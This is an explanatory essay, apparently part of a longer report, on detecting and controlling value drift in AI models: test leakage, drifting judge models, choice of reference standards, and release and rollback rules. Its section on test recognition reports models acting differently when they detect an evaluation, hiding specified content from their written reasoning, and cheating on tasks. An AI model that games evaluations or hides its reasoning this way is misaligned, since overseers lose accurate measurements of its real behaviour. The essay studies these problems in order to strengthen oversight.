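Held-out questions can end up in the training data unless someone keeps them out. Newspapers publish their tests, and people discuss them on X. The Washington Post, Anthropic and Brookings have all published code or data on GitHub. A model that trains on recent posts may then learn the expected answers. It could also pick up a bias from people's arguments about the test.

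Searching the training data for exact copies of the survey questions will miss some leaks, because Liu and colleagues' models picked up opinions on the questions from rewordings alone. A better check is to write new questions that match the old ones in subject and difficulty. If a new version of the model gives balanced answers to the old questions but favors one side on the new ones, it has probably learned how to answer the old questions specifically.

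Keeping test questions private makes it harder for outsiders to scrutinise the test. Brookings criticises OpenAI for giving no way to reproduce its evaluation and little detail on how it wrote the 500 prompts. It argues that the companies' tests are too opaque for outsiders to know whether developers can game them. But a fully published set would soon be useless for testing a model that keeps reading the internet. A reasonable compromise is for an independent body to hold the private questions, publish the method and a sample, and release old questions once it has replaced them.

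Testing with search turned on can also leak questions, because the model's search queries may reveal them to the platform. A developer that trains on user interactions should also keep test conversations out of the next training set.

### Judges that drift

Open answers take a long time to score by hand, so developers usually have a judge model grade them. If the developer updates the judge, the scores can change even though the tested model's answers haven't. For example, if the updated judge classed an extra 3% of the answers as favouring rent caps, the tested model would appear to have shifted by 3 points.

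Even graders from the same period can disagree. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which GPT-5 replaced Claude as the grader. Scores for Llama 4 differed most. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of responses as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do the task, or when one side got better arguments and more evidence. Claude marked such pairs down. Neither interpretation is obviously wrong, but a developer that switched graders between model versions could mistake the difference for drift.

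Developers should store every answer and rescore the old ones whenever the judge changes. The text of those answers hasn't changed, so any change in their scores comes from the judge. People should also grade a small sample each time, because a judge trained on the same posts as the tested model might acquire the same bias and fail to detect it.

### Models that recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

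A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

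A model's behaviour in a test seems to depend more on what it thinks the test is about than on whether it recognises the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong objective changed the rate in the opposite direction. All six models did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use, so recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is.

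*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment that added one line to the prompt, saying that the task was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on the task fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate barely moved (57% to 53%). This seems to contradict the previous point, but the added line gives the model a fair hint about the objective. The result concerns a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

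None of these experiments tested political positions, but the risk also applies to value evaluations, because a list of questions on abortion, taxes and immigration is easy to recognise as a test. Suppose a model favours one side in 60% of its answers in ordinary use, but in only 50% when it recognises a test of political balance. If it recognises the test 40% of the time, testers will measure 56%. If the next version recognises it 90% of the time, they will measure 51% and conclude that the model has become more balanced, although its answers to users have not changed.

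Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to tell whether this has happened. In the institute's tests, recent models could leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though not consistently over very long texts. GPT-6 Astra could also solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while the best earlier models could only do this with problems that would take about 6 minutes.

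Testers can measure whether awareness of the test's objective changes a model's answers by running part of the question set with an added line that names the objective. They can also hide value questions inside ordinary tasks and compare the results with a sample of real conversations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with simulated deployment, monitoring of real use and adversarial audits. Sampling a model's public replies on X would be a useful check that outsiders could also carry out, though search results and the system prompt affect those replies too.

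### Who chooses the reference

Testers can detect drift by comparing a model's answers with those of an earlier version, even if they disagree about which values are right. Deciding whether to accept a change is harder because it requires a standard, and Anthropic says "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

There are several possible standards for judging a model's answers, and they conflict. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, so they lean left by the standard of American opinion, but the same answers might look ordinary in a country that abolished it long ago. Presenting both sides avoids choosing a population, but The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or human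 rights. Governments have their own standards too. A Trump administration order requires "ideological neutrality" from models that federal agencies buy, and Brookings notes that the order counts concepts such as systemic racism as ideological bias.

Users' perceptions could also serve as the reference. Research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors, described by Stanford's business school, found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in several popular models. A small change to the prompt produced answers that more users trusted. A developer who adopted this standard would have to choose a representative panel, because relying on complaints posted on X would let the loudest users set the reference.

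A change isn't legitimate just because the developer intended it. According to Brookings, Grok answered in July 2025 that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next version's answer was low fertility rates. This change was deliberate, so it wasn't drift. But the platform's owner replaced an answer he disliked, and users had no public standard from which to know what to expect.

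A change in the model's values has a better claim to legitimacy if the developer announces and explains it before training, and later tests show that the values changed only on the intended subjects.

### Release limits and rollback

Developers should set the release limit before they see the results. A common but poor rule is to release a version if it shows no statistically significant change. With only 200 answers per version, a version with a real shift of 5 points would pass about 83% of the time, and a developer could make it more likely to pass by running an even smaller test.

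It is safer to require evidence that the change is small. The developer calculates a 95% confidence interval for the shift from the fixed reference and releases the version only if the whole interval lies within, say, 2 points of zero. A model that hasn't changed needs about 13,100 independent answers per version to have an 80% chance of passing. Testers collect more answers if the interval crosses the limit, and the developer holds the release back if the interval lies entirely outside it. Each major subject also needs its own limit, because the overall average can hide a large shift on one subject.

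Rollback means restoring the previous version after a release goes wrong. The developer has to keep the old weights with the matching system prompt and search settings, and check regularly that the combination still runs. Releasing a new version to a small share of users first limits the damage, but the developer should judge that trial with the value questions as well as users' ratings.

Restoring the old weights is more reliable than trying to train the drift away, but the previous version may not be the right one to restore. If the drift was slow, last week's model has drifted nearly as far as the current one, so the developer has to go back to a version whose drift from the fixed reference was still within the limit.

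The developer then removes the suspect posts, and any answers the drifted versions wrote, from the training data before training again. Rolling back the weights doesn't remove the posts from the platform, so the restored model can still find them through search. Testers therefore need to repeat the runs with retrieval on.
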